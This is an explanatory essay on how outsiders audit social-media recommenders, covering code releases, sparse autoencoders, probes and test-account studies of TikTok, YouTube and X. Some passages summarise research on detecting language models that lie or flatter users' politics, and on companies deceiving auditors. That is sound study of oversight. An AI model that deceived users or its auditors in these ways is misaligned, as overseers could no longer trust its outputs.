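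The self-harm case depends on those associations. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the August release, finds that the formula has about sixty terms, one of which adds 0.004 for every second the model predicts the viewer will spend on a post. If the model predicts that someone in distress will spend a minute on a post about self-harm, this term adds 0.24, nearly as much as the angry post's entire score. The blogger warns against reading such sums too literally, because much depends on how the model scales its predictions. Still, the code shows that this term raises a post's score for longer predicted viewing, regardless of why the person lingers. It does not show how often the model would predict that someone in distress will linger on a self-harm post, or for whom.

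Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* applies the same reasoning to politics. It argues that X's biases used to be visible in the source code but are now in the trained model, which has learned that emotional and insulting posts draw reactions. It also describes the model as having a built-in preference for right-wing extremist content. The code can neither support nor refute that second claim. Evidence on politics has to come from outside the repository, for instance from an experiment with nearly 5,000 X users that Nature Asia's *Social sciences* (2026) summarises.

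### What code releases have been good for

The best argument for publishing code is that readers of Twitter's code found in 2023 that it favored paying subscribers. The March release multiplied the scores of subscribers' posts by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. This deliberate preference was written as a number, so readers needed no model to find it. By July, the code also applied boosts of 1.1 and 1.3 to creators eligible to sell subscriptions.

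Even here the code showed only the boost to a post's score, not the resulting change in its audience. The Knight First Amendment Institute pointed out that a subscriber's reach might grow by a factor of less than 2 or more than 4. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a post needs a score of 0.50 to appear on someone's screen. Multiplying by 4 raises a post from 0.10 to 0.40, which is still too low to appear, but raises another from 0.15 to 0.60, which gains it a viewer. Only Twitter could have measured the total change in reach, by running an experiment.

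Later releases show that such a preference can disappear from the code without necessarily ending. By September 2025 the explicit multipliers were gone from the running code, but X still passed the author's paid status to the ranking model. The model could have learned to favour subscribers, penalise them or ignore them. helloai, in *X just open sourced its algorithm*, found no explicit boost for paying users or for Musk in the rewritten system, and noted that the model might have learned one. The European Commission fined X in December 2025 partly over the design of the checkmark, but not over its role in ranking.

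Source code can also provide evidence against an accusation, such as the complaint that X favours the right. Bekavac and Mayer found that Grok could label posts as left, right or neutral, but they confirmed that no filter, multiplier or model input in the release used the label. A comment in the code describes it as only for metrics. They also found that X could log how many posts of each leaning it had served to a given user, though logging was off by default. It is unknown how unreleased services might use those logs, so the finding clears only the published ranking code.

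Reading the code can also reveal some design faults. For example, a discount that multiplies scores by 0.75 raises negative ones, turning −0.20 into −0.15. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, X avoids this by moving every negative score into a narrow band just above zero, below all the posts that scored well, before it applies the discounts. A careful reader could have caught Facebook's uncapped ranking scores the same way.

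A reader who knows the history of recommender systems can sometimes guess where a harm will appear. In the August code, X raises the reply weight from 5 to 20 for original posts between people who follow each other. This resembles Facebook's 2018 change, so it may have the same side effect. With a reply weight of 20, the angry post in the example scores 1.02 and the calm one 0.25, so the ratio between their scores grows from under 3 to about 4. The side effect is only a prediction, since friends may reply to each other for better reasons than strangers do, but auditors can use it to decide which posts to measure and what to compare them with.

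Bekavac and Mayer see this as the main use of a partial release. Where the code leaves a question open, an auditor can request the specific information that is missing: the weight values used in production, Grok's instructions and error rates, or the model's scores for matched pairs of posts that differ only in whether the author pays. The two also argue that code helps locate the cause of a skew measured from outside, by separating the effects of candidate selection, the weights and paid status. Twitter's researchers had no such explanation when they published their figures on politicians.

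This analysis assumes that the published code is the code X runs. Messing saw no sign in 2023 that the files were inauthentic, but they quickly went out of date. Musk had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours, but the original repository received only two substantive updates, in July 2023 and September 2025. Amnesty International (2025) used the public code to assess X's part in the racist riots in Britain in the summer of 2024, but the newest version available was already a year old when the riots happened. It could show what X had earlier designed its ranking to reward, but it was weaker evidence of how the feed worked during the riots.

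In July 2026 Musk promised to open X's whole codebase and let third parties check it against the running system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026). Pensler reports in *Auf GitHub* that some academics saw the ranking code before the August release, though X did not name them. Seeing the files early is a much weaker test than comparing them with the code on X's servers.

### TikTok's code behind closed doors

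TikTok has not published its recommender, but it offered to let Oracle, which hosts its American data, review the source code for signs of foreign interference. The offer was part of a plan to keep the United States from forcing TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell it. In 2024 the Justice Department told a federal appeals court that the review was impractical. It said the code ran to about two billion lines and cited Oracle's estimate that a review would take three years, during which TikTok would keep changing the code.

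Two billion lines is more than 3,000 times the size of the release that Bekavac and Mayer audited, although the figure covers far more than the recommender. The estimate also predates AI models that can trace a signal through a large codebase in hours, so size is probably less of an obstacle now. Even a quick review would have been better suited to the government's purpose than to finding unintended harms. The government feared covert manipulation, and a hidden instruction to promote or bury a topic may at least exist as a line of code that someone can find.

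The dispute ended in a joint venture, which took over TikTok's American operations in January 2026. The executive order that approved the plan, signed in September 2025, called for trusted security partners to monitor the algorithm and software updates, and for recommendation models that use Americans' data to be retrained. Under the venture's published terms, Oracle is the security partner. It helps to review and validate the source code continuously, and hosts the recommender in its American cloud, while the venture retrains and tests the recommender on American users' data. Oracle therefore has lasting access that no outside researcher has had. But retraining can change what people see without changing the code, so Oracle could approve every line and still not know what the retrained model would show a fifteen-year-old.

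## Would access to the trained model be enough?

An auditor with white-box access to TikTok's recommender would have the learned weights, which a code review leaves out, and the activations, the numbers the model computes internally each time it scores an item. The auditor could make up a fifteen-year-old's viewing history, run it through the model and see the score it gives any video, without waiting for a real teenager to see that video. Most of the public evidence on how well such methods work comes from language models and from small recommenders that researchers trained themselves.

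### Paired inputs and probes

The simplest test is to change one input and compare the scores. For example, X's ranking model takes the author's paid status as an input. An auditor who had the model could score the same post for the same viewer twice, once with the author marked as a subscriber and once without. Suppose, with invented numbers, that subscriber status raises the predicted chance of a reply from 0.020 to 0.025. At X's published reply weight of 5, that would add 0.025 to the post's score. The average difference over many thousands of real viewers and posts would show whether subscriber status tends to raise scores.

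Paid status is easy to test because it has its own input, but no input records whether a viewer is in crisis. If a ranking model responds to distress at all, it does so through signs in the viewing history, such as what the person watched at three in the morning and for how long.

An auditor can look for such traces with a probe, a small classifier trained to predict something already known about each user from the model's activations. With Instagram's ranking model and Meta's survey of how teenagers felt about their bodies, an auditor could train a probe on most of the group, then test whether it identified the unhappy teenagers among the rest. This might well work. *Encoded but Exposed* (2026) cites earlier studies in which researchers recovered private attributes from a recommender's embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each user or item), and one that inferred gender from ratings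 alone. But success would show only that the information is in the model. To find out whether the ranking uses it, the auditor would have to alter the activations that encode it and check whether the scores change.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

A probe can find only what the auditor has thought to look for, so it is poorly suited to finding harms that nobody anticipated. A sparse autoencoder is a second, simpler network that needs no labelled examples. It rewrites the recommender's internal numbers as a list of features, most of which are zero or close to zero for any one item. The auditor hopes that each remaining feature corresponds to something a person can name.

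Klenitskiy, Vasilev and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Sequential Recommendation Models*, use the standard version:

features: h = ReLU(Wx + b)

reconstruction: x̂ = W′h + b′

loss: L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

Here x is a list of numbers from inside the recommender. The matrix W and the offsets b turn it into feature values, and ReLU replaces any negative value with zero. A second matrix and set of offsets then produce an approximation of x from the features. The first part of the loss is the squared error of this approximation. The second is the sum of the feature values multiplied by λ, a constant the researchers choose, so every feature the autoencoder uses adds to the loss. Training adjusts both matrices and both sets of offsets to minimize the loss.

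Suppose λ is 0.1 and the autoencoder can describe a film in two ways. With a "horror" feature at 0.9 and a "1980s" feature at 0.4, it rebuilds the film's numbers with a squared error of 0.04, so the loss is 0.04 + 0.1 × 1.3 = 0.17. With ten features that sum to 3.0, the error falls to 0.01 but the loss is 0.31. Training favours the shorter description, which is also the one a person could read. Someone then names each feature by looking at which items activate it most. *Opening the Black Box* (2025), which applies the technique to recommenders' bias towards popular items, describes a stricter variant that keeps only the K largest features and sets the rest to zero.

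Recommenders need one more change. Many of them score an item by combining its embedding with the user's, so a small error in either can reorder the feed. Arviv, Elisha and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Interaction-Aware Monosemantic Concepts in Recommender Systems*, therefore added a term for errors in the scores themselves:

L = α‖e − ẽ‖² + β × average of (ŷ − ỹ)² + sparsity penalties

The first term compares an embedding e with its reconstruction ẽ. The second compares ŷ, the recommender's original score for a user and an item, with ỹ, its score for the reconstructed pair.

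### Readable features in small recommenders

Arviv and colleagues tried this on a matrix factorisation model and a small neural network, which they trained on film ratings from MovieLens and listening records from Last.FM. GPT-4.5 named each feature based on the items that activated it most. Some features matched genres, although the models had learned only from who watched or played what. In the matrix factorisation model, the fifty films that most activated the comedy feature were all comedies, and the top fifty for the horror feature were all horror films. Other features responded to 1990s action films or older classics, and each model had one that responded to popularity. But only four of the top ten films for the matrix factorisation model's animation feature were animated, and the neural network had a feature for 1990s action films but none for action films in general.

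Readable features are of little use to an auditor if they describe the model inaccurately. Without the term for score errors, the rebuilt embeddings reproduced the recommender's top-thirty lists poorly. Increasing that term's weight made the lists match more closely, but the features were most coherent at intermediate weights.

Klenitskiy and colleagues measured a similar trade-off in small transformers. They replaced the internal numbers of a working recommender with the autoencoder's reconstruction and checked how near the top it still ranked the film that each user chose next. With λ at 0.1, their preferred setting, the quality score barely fell, from 0.100 to 0.098, but the autoencoder used about 102 features at a time to describe 64 numbers, so it hardly condensed them. With λ at 0.3 it used about nine features and the score fell to 0.087, and at 0.4 it used fewer than three and the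 score fell to 0.058. At the preferred setting, the best feature for each genre had an average correlation of 0.44 with that genre, from 0.29 for crime to 0.71 for horror.

Alfasi, Rzezak and Schechter (2026), in *Monosemanticity in Recommender Systems*, tested whether such features control what people see. Their recommender was a matrix factorisation model of shopping on Amazon Fashion. They used a "Matryoshka" autoencoder, in which the first five features must rebuild each item unaided, then the first ten, and so on up to all fifty:

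L = sum over m of αₘ‖x − x̂₍ₘ₎‖² + λ‖h‖₁

In this formula, x̂₍ₘ₎ is the reconstruction from the first m features. The design pushes the early features to be broad and lets the later ones specialise. Claude Opus 4.5 labelled the features, and six of the fifty responded to women's clothing.

Multiplying those six features by 1.5 raised the share of women's products in fifty shoppers' recommendations from 53% to 54%, and halving them lowered it to 52%. Alfasi and colleagues take this as evidence that the features influence recommendations, and bras and lingerie did become less common when they turned the features down. But a shift of one percentage point suggests that the model recommends women's clothing mostly because of things other than these six features. If an auditor found a "self-harm" feature this weak, turning it down would barely change the feed.

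| Study | Recommender | Data | Numbers to rebuild | Features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arviv and colleagues | Matrix factorisation; small neural network | MovieLens 1M; Last.FM | 20; 100 | 22; 70 |
| Klenitskiy and colleagues | Three-layer transformers | MovieLens 20M; Music4All | 64 | 2,048 |
| Alfasi and colleagues | Matrix factorisation | Amazon Fashion | 20 | 50 |

These models are far below production scale. The Amazon Fashion recommender has 20 learned numbers for each of about 436,000 shoppers and 182,000 products, some 12 million in total, or about 50 megabytes. Even the miniature that X released as a demonstration in May 2026 was sixty times larger. But size may not be the main obstacle. In *Efficient Learning of Sparse Representations from Interactions*, Vančura and Alves (2026) built sparse, partly readable embeddings directly into a production-grade model for selecting candidates,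 making the embeddings ten times smaller with no loss of accuracy.

Interpretability researchers have put far more work into language models than into recommender systems, and two leading teams have moved away from trying to understand language models completely. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says Anthropic's team used to seek a full account of a network's mechanisms but now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations and tracing the causes of unwanted behaviour. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar change at Google DeepMind. Full accounts are difficult partly because large weights can connect features that never occur together in real data, so a connection that looks important may do nothing useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026), in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny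 language model*, were still working on this problem in a single-layer network. However, an auditor may not need a full account, since tracing one harm to its cause is a smaller job than explaining a whole model.

### Who is hurt by a hundred sad videos?

Better tools might let an auditor find a clean feature for sad videos in a full-size model and show that it raises the scores of such videos for people who linger on them. The auditor would then know something important about the ranking, but not whether watching a hundred sad videos in a row had hurt anyone.

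Suppose a film student collecting material on grief and a girl whose brother has just died have identical viewing histories. The model receives the same inputs for both, so it computes the same activations and scores and shows them the same hundred videos. If the videos harm only the girl, nobody could discover that by examining the model, because nothing inside it differs between the two viewers.

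The total harm a recommender does can be written as a sum over its users:

total harm = sum over users u of d(u, s₁, s₂, …, s_T)

Access to the trained model would not be enough to measure the damage that a series of feeds does to a user over time. The model's weights help determine each feed, but measuring that damage requires evidence about people. Even the feeds can't be worked out from the model alone, because they depend on how the user responds. An auditor who ran the model repeatedly to simulate a month of use would have to invent a user who responds to each batch, and the results would be only as realistic as that invented user.

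Part of this objection also applies to outside testing, because a test account can record a feed but cannot be harmed by it. The objection therefore shows only that auditors cannot answer the question from the weights alone, and it gives no reason to favour black-box methods over white-box ones.

### Leads and causes

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Kolt and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case for giving auditors access to the model. They argue that tests run without that access miss problems an auditor with the model could find. But they do not claim that the weights are enough. They also want "outside-the-box" access, meaning training data, documentation, deployment details and the company's own test results, partly because an auditor cannot judge a system's effects on society without knowing how it is used.

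An outside tester can show that a failure exists only by finding an input that triggers it, and there are far too many possible inputs to try them all. An auditor with the model can search for such inputs using gradients, which measure how much the output would change if each input changed slightly. For a recommender, the search might start from an ordinary teenager's history and look for the changes that would most increase the predicted viewing time for self-harm videos. It could find a combination that nobody would have thought to script into a test account, such as fitness videos followed by late-night sessions. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that gradient search is harder with text, because words cannot change by small amounts, and a list of watched videos has the same problem. Any history the search found would be only a lead until someone checked whether real users had similar histories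 and what they went on to see.

White-box access also lets an auditor study components separately. A skewed feed might be caused by the selection of candidates, the ranking model or a later filter, and someone who sees only the finished feed may be unable to tell which. Even with this access, finding the cause can take a long time. Facebook's search for its ranking fault took five months.

Casper and colleagues also argue that examining a model's internals can provide evidence that a problem is absent, whereas no finite number of outside tests can prove its absence. Their example is a chatbot that might flatter its users' political views. If a classifier cannot predict from the chatbot's activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal, the chatbot is unlikely to be adjusting its answers to match the user's politics. The same reasoning works for a recommender that might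 discriminate, because discrimination requires the model to treat groups differently. It fails for the film student and the grieving girl, because the harm there comes from treating two people exactly alike.

Companies object that such access would expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors either run their analyses through an interface that never releases the weights or work in a secure room at the company, much as international inspectors visit nuclear sites. An auditor could also develop tests on a mock model and then submit them to run on the real one.

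Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, treat black-box access as the minimum for a useful audit. Black-box tests measure how the system behaves in practice and do not depend on how it works inside. This matters for recommenders because companies keep changing them. An auditor can repeat the same test after X replaces its ranking model, but would have to retrain any probe or autoencoder.

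### Access against data and computing power

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what access is worth compared with other things an auditor could ask for. In their first experiment they trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data and deliberately gave them different gaps between two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 0|

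A simulated auditor, also a neural network, then estimated each classifier's gap. The researchers varied the number of queries the auditor could make (from 4 to 100), its size (from 500 to 200,000 parameters) and how much of the classifier it could access, from predictions alone to every hidden layer.

Data and computing power mattered more than access. For the larger auditors, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10. A bigger auditor cut it by 0.02 to 0.10, and more access cut it by 0.01 to 0.03. Goyal and colleagues' explanation is that a gap between groups is a difference between averages of the model's outputs, so the outputs already contain the information and the auditor mostly needs more of them.

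The Instagram finding has the same form, since it compares the average share of body-focused content in two groups of teenagers' feeds. By this reasoning, collecting more feeds would improve that comparison more than inspecting the weights would. But none of the models that Goyal and colleagues audited was a recommender. The 1,650 classifiers took five inputs each and had no users whose reactions could change what came next. The simulated auditor had also practised on over a thousand classifiers whose gaps were known, which no auditor of TikTok will be able to do.

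Access mattered much more when the company might be cheating. In the second experiment, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the auditor had to detect this. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, auditors who saw only predictions stayed at about 0.5 however many queries they made. Access to the raw score and all the hidden layers raised the average to about 0.7. A company could similarly deceive an auditor of its recommender by returning scores that real users' feeds do not reflect. Access may therefore be most useful for checking the company's honesty.

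The third experiment tested probes on lies told by four large language models. With full access and the most data, the probes scored 0.99 on the kind of lie they were trained on but averaged only 0.67 on other kinds. A probe trained to recognise last year's self-harm videos might similarly do badly once people adopted new slang and imagery.

### Imitation models and official explanations

An auditor who cannot get the model may try to build a copy. The Markup, a news outlet, did this with Amazon's product rankings by training a model on listings scraped from the site. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, repeated the exercise with five imitation models, whose accuracy on unseen listings ranged from 69% to 72%. They then applied SHAP, a standard method that varies a model's inputs to estimate how much each one contributed to a prediction. In The Markup's model, the most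 important input was whether the product was an Amazon brand, followed by its reviews. In another model of the same type, also with 69% accuracy, the order of importance was different.

If nearly every Amazon-brand product is also sold by Amazon, an imitation of the recommender that uses only the brand will make nearly the same predictions as one that uses only the seller. Their predictions would differ when an outside brand starts selling through Amazon, which is the sort of case an auditor wants to understand. Amazon could also dispute any finding by pointing to an equally accurate imitation that does not support it.

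Rawal and colleagues propose skipping the imitation. Their method learns a contribution for each feature, so that the contributions of any subset add up to a reasonable guess at Amazon's actual ranking. Like the explanations based on imitations, it found that being an Amazon brand mattered most, but it also showed that being sold by Amazon mattered, which those explanations had missed. Still, the method is itself a model fitted to scraped listings, and it measures how well a feature predicts the ranking. Products sold by Amazon might rank higher because they arrive sooner, for instance, in which case the seller would predict the ranking without causing it.

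Platforms also publish their own explanations, such as TikTok's reasons for recommending a particular video. *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds* (Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou, 2024) compared those reasons with what its test accounts had done. Some reasons were generic, such as that the video was popular in the user's country, and others were false. One account had never commented on anything, yet TikTok gave the reason "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the videos it received. The researchers could recognise this as false because they ran the account and knew everything it had done. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) warns that auditors who rely on such explanations end up judging a platform by its own possibly inaccurate information.

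## What can test accounts show?

An auditor who runs a test account supplies almost everything the platform knows about the account's user. This is how researchers could tell that some of TikTok's explanations for its recommendations were false. The method works without the company's help, even if the ranking model can't be interpreted.

### Inventing a user

Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025), in *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, asked whether TikTok treated Democratic and Republican supporters alike. Nature published their audit as *Systematic partisan content skews in TikTok during the 2024 US elections* (2026).

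Each week from the end of April to early November 2024, researchers opened 21 new TikTok accounts and used location-masking software to place them in New York, Texas or Georgia. Nine accounts spent their first day watching up to 400 videos that favoured the Democrats, and nine watched up to 400 that favoured the Republicans. The other three skipped this stage and served as controls. For the next six days, every account watched whatever the For You page showed, ten videos at a time, with an hour's pause between batches to avoid TikTok's bot detection.

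The accounts received about 284,000 recommendations. The researchers used three language models to classify the videos from their transcripts, taking a vote on whether each was political and which party it praised or attacked. Only 23% of the unique videos had a transcript, but a sample of the others had a similar partisan mix. The researchers then paired each Democratic account with a Republican one from the same state and week, and compared equal lengths of feed.

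Republican-trained accounts received about 11.8% more videos in line with their party than Democratic-trained accounts did, while Democratic-trained accounts received about 7.5% more videos from the opposing side. Videos attacking a party accounted for most of the difference, which persisted after the researchers controlled for views, likes and follower counts. Only 323 of the 567 runs were usable, because TikTok shut down some accounts and internet failures stopped others. The team had planned to continue until after the presidential inauguration in January 2025, but TikTok tightened its bot detection after 11 November, which ended the collection.

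Other auditors add precautions. *Empire Amplifier* (2026), an audit of YouTube in Kyrgyzstan, used each account only once so that the history from one run could not affect the next. *Auditing Algorithmic Personalization in TikTok Comment Sections* (2026) trained partisan accounts and, before measuring anything else, checked their feeds to see whether TikTok had detected the leaning. Without that check, an auditor who finds no difference between groups can't tell whether the platform treats them alike or the training failed.

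Because Ibrahim and colleagues assigned each account its history, a difference too large for chance must come from how TikTok responded to those histories. But TikTok may have responded to something other than party. Many of the largest Republican channels in their data belonged to independent influencers, while politicians, talk shows and news outlets dominated the Democratic list. A ranking model might treat those styles of video differently without classifying them by their politics.

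The comparison also doesn't show how many people see such feeds, since hardly anyone watches 400 partisan videos in a day. Suppose an account that lingers on every sad video ends up with a feed that is 30% about self-harm (an invented figure). The auditor has learned how TikTok would respond to a teenager who behaved like that, but not whether one teenager in ten does or one in 100,000.

### The dispute over YouTube

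Researchers have debated this gap mainly in the case of YouTube, which critics accused of gradually leading viewers from ordinary politics to extremism through its recommendations.

Haroon, Wojcieszak and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing YouTube’s recommendation system for ideologically congenial, extreme, and problematic recommendations*, trained 100,000 test accounts. They scored each video's politics by looking at the people who had shared it on Twitter:

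slant = (R − L) ÷ (R + L)

Here R and L count the well-known right-wing and left-wing figures whom those people followed. If they followed 30 on the right and 10 on the left, the slant is (30 − 10) ÷ (30 + 10) = 0.5, on a scale from −1 to +1. Each account watched 30 seconds of each of 100 videos, all from one of five bands ranging from very left to very right. It then opened its homepage, and after that followed a chain of recommendations by always playing the video YouTube had lined up next.

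The top homepage recommendation was very left for 58% of the very-left accounts and very right for 65.5% of the very-right ones. Further along the chain of recommendations, very-right accounts received 37% more very-right videos than at the start, but very-left accounts had no such increase in very-left videos. The like-minded videos hardly became more extreme, moving from an average slant of 0.77 to 0.79 on the right and from −0.75 to −0.79 on the left. Channels that earlier researchers had listed as conspiratorial, extremist or otherwise problematic supplied 1.2% of recommendations at the first step and 2.5% at the tenth. About 36% of the accounts received at least one recommendation from these channels.

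These accounts played whatever came next, which real people don't do, as Haroon and colleagues acknowledge. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2024) tried to separate the recommender's influence from the viewer's own choices. They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel of 87,988 Americans, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. For each history, four bots watched the same 60 videos as the person. The control bot then watched the person's next 60 videos, while the other three stopped imitating the person and followed fixed rules. One played the video lined up next, one picked at random from the sidebar, and one picked at random from the homepage.

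preference = partisanship of the control bot's videos − partisanship of the rule-following bot's videos

A positive result means the person watched more partisan videos than the recommender would have supplied. After allowing for the mix of videos in the history, all three rules gave positive results: 0.029 for the next video, 0.016 for the sidebar and 0.047 for the homepage. These differences are roughly a fifth to three-fifths of the standard deviation of the partisanship scores, which was 0.08. The gap was small for centrists and largest for the heaviest far-right viewers. In a second experiment, bots with a far-right history switched to moderate videos. Far-right recommendations almost disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but some remained on the homepage.

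The two sets of findings conflict less than they seem to, because they use different baselines. Suppose, with invented numbers, that far-right videos make up 1% of YouTube's recommendations to an average account, 40% of its recommendations to a heavy far-right viewer, and 60% of what that viewer actually watches. The viewer's recommendations then contain forty times the average account's share of far-right videos, but a third less than the share in the viewer's own watching. Haroon and colleagues' comparisons resemble the one with the average account, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues' resemble the one with the viewer's own watching.

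In *The Amplification Paradox in Recommender Systems*, Horta Ribeiro, Veselovsky and West (2023) offer an explanation of how a recommender can favour extreme videos without driving people to watch them. They simulated 600 users and 600 items on five topics from far left to far right. The extreme topics appealed strongly to only a few users. The simulated recommender suggested items that similar users had already consumed. When users picked at random from its suggestions, as a naive bot does, the far-right share of recommendations rose from about 13% to 17% in twenty steps for those who began with one far-right item. When users picked by taste, they consumed less extreme content on average than if they had chosen by taste from the whole catalogue.

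In this model, the drift depends on how niche a topic is, so Japanese carpentry would behave the same way as extremism. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues ran the model with only one set of parameters and compare it to an existence proof. It shows that a simple mechanism could produce both findings, but not whether YouTube works that way.

A person's own taste is also a doubtful baseline for some harms. A feed that gave someone in crisis slightly fewer self-harm videos than they would have looked up would count as reducing their exposure, but it could still seriously harm them. Hosseinmardi and colleagues' control has a related weakness, because the people in the panel were using YouTube with its recommendations switched on. If those recommendations had helped form someone's taste for far-right videos, a comparison with a bot that replayed the person's history would still count that taste as entirely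 their own.

Neither side still defends the early view that YouTube's recommendations lead viewers sharply towards extremism. YouTube does personalise political recommendations, but Haroon and colleagues found only small increases in extremity along the recommendation chain. The direction of any political tilt is less settled. Haroon and colleagues found a tilt to the right, even for accounts trained on equal amounts of very-left and very-right content. Ibrahim and colleagues report in *Auditing TikTok’s Algorithm During the Most Consequential Election of Our Lives* that their laboratory had earlier found a left-leaning skew on YouTube. According to Dolan (2023), in *YouTube’s recommendation system exhibits left-leaning bias, new study suggests*, that earlier study found that YouTube moved viewers away from far-right videos faster than from far-left ones. The two audits measured different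 things, so both could be right.

Further experiments may not settle the argument. YouTube changed its recommender in 2019 to reduce borderline content, and Hosseinmardi and colleagues point out in a 2023 preprint that nobody can recreate the earlier version to test claims about it. Their bots also watched each video for only about half as long as the person whose history they were following, to fit months of viewing into two or three days, and those histories covered only desktop computers. YouTube has since withdrawn the data interface functions that made many such studies possible, according to *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025).

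### An audit of audits

An auditor has to decide how many accounts a bot should follow and how far it should scroll, usually without knowing whether the choice matters. In *Auditing the audits*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2024) tested such choices on a platform they had built themselves, so they knew its rules. They trained models to predict likes and retweets from Twitter feeds that volunteers had donated through a browser extension. They then simulated two feeds for 6,363 French accounts, using real tweets from March 2023. One feed sorted tweets by the predicted chance of a like plus that of a retweet, and the other put the newest first.

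| Simulated accounts | Median age of a post, newest first | Median age of a post, ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Following 10 to 100 others | 2.76 hours | 4.78 hours |
| Following realistic numbers | 46.9 minutes | 4.52 hours |

When accounts followed few others, posts in the ranked feed were less than twice as old as those in the newest-first feed. When they followed a realistic number, the ranked feed's posts were almost six times as old, because a newest-first feed has more fresh posts when more people supply them. An auditor whose bots followed few accounts would have badly underestimated how much ranking changes the age of the posts people see. Real test accounts have also followed too few others. In a 2020 audit of Twitter, they followed between 55 and 59 accounts, whereas three-quarters of Twitter's users followed more than 150.

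Session length also affects how the two feeds compare. In the first 10 posts, the median age was about 25 minutes in the newest-first feed and four and a half hours in the ranked one. In the first 50, the median rose to 66 minutes in the newest-first feed and barely changed in the ranked one. The volunteers typically read about 30 posts in a session.

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti also made the type of political comparison that Twitter's researchers had published. Across all users, ranking favoured the right, and tweets by far-right members of parliament appeared 69.6% more often in the ranked feed than in the newest-first one. When they grouped users by political leaning, the ranking mostly favoured each user's own side. Far-left users, for example, saw 42.2% more tweets from communist members and 30.8% fewer from the centrist governing party.

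In one large exception, far-left users also saw more tweets from some far-right politicians, in some cases about twice as many. Those politicians shared the users' hostility to elites, which a left-right scale does not measure.

Even the choice of what to count could reverse a result. Ranking increased the number of times far-left users saw tweets from La France Insoumise, a far-left party, by 34.4%, but reduced the number of far-left users who saw at least one by 9.7%. Twitter's own researchers had counted people reached rather than total views.

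These figures all come from a simulation that used only likes and retweets, included no posts from strangers, and did not let one day's behaviour affect the next day's feed. It can show that an auditor's settings are capable of changing the result, but the change could be much larger or smaller on X or TikTok.

### Rerunning an audit of TikTok

In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Skurla and colleagues (2025) tried to rerun two published audits of TikTok in January and February 2025, more than three and a half years after the older one. The work took about nine person-months. One team's code was incomplete, and the link to the other's code was dead. TikTok had changed its web pages, and about one video in four was now an advertisement. One of the original scripts had bots look for videos about a sports event that was long over.

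The rebuilt audit used pairs of accounts. Both accounts in a pair scrolled through 250 videos in each of four sessions, but only one liked certain videos, watched them for longer, or followed their creators. The other was the control. The researchers also ran two accounts that behaved identically, to see how much feeds differ by chance. On average, the videos in those two feeds were only 10% similar by hashtag, whereas the older audit had reported a 35% overlap between matched accounts. An auditor who compared just one trained account with one control could easily mistake this ordinary variation for a response to the trained account's behavior.

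The main findings had also changed. In the earlier audits, following a creator had the strongest effect on the feed, and watching a video had about as much effect as liking it. In 2025, watching had the strongest effect. The earlier researchers had found little extra effect from watching more than 75% of a video, but Mosnar and colleagues found a strong effect when a bot played videos four times.

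The new result could mean that TikTok now relies more on what people watch and less on what they say they like, but it may also be partly due to the website not passing the bots' clicks on to the ranking model. When the team used European data protection law to request TikTok's records on its bots, most of the likes and follows were missing. Records for ordinary accounts that used only the website had the same gap. *When 'For You' Isn't For You* (2026) describes a way to run test accounts in TikTok's mobile app instead, which its researchers used to examine the "Not Interested" button.

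The choice of metric could also change the conclusion, including how strongly location appears to affect a feed. If two videos have ten different hashtags between them and share two, a strict measure of similarity gives 20%, while a looser one counts any shared hashtag as a full match and gives 100%. When Mosnar and colleagues moved accounts to other countries, the feeds had about a tenth of the similarity found among American accounts on the strict measure. On the looser measure, similarity fell only from 80–90% to about 65%.

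TikTok banned five of the bots towards the end of the audit and another fifteen afterwards. In Italy it banned them so quickly that the researchers had to give up. They suspect the cause was faulty proxy servers, which placed some accounts in the wrong country. Companies have good reason to remove fake accounts, since influence campaigns also use them, but in doing so they can stop an audit without intending to.

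### Language models as users

A test account that follows a fixed script behaves more simply than a real user. For example, it may like every video with a certain hashtag and ignore the rest. In *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) replaced the script with OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. They wrote 14 personas based on American census figures and a Pew Research Center survey of political types, and gave each persona 80 accounts on X. They gave the model the text of each post and the persona's description, and its output determined whether the account liked the post, followed its author, read the replies or ignored it.

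The 1,120 accounts ran from 5 to 28 November 2024, starting on the day of the presidential election. Each held eight ten-minute sessions a day, half on the ranked For You feed and half on the newest-first Following feed. Amplification here is the change in a type of post's share of the feed:

amplification = (share of For You ÷ share of Following) − 1

| Type of post | Share of Following feed | Amplification, all accounts | Left-leaning accounts | Right-leaning accounts |
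|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 3.9% | +39.2% | +80.3% | −4.0%* |
| Polarising | 14.0% | +32.3% | +36.9% | +25.8% |
| Political | 38.0% | +14.2% | +18.1% | +8.7% |
| Right-leaning | 14.9% | +23.3% | +22.3% | +24.5% |
| Left-leaning | 6.5% | −6.1%* | −1.4%* | −17.0% |

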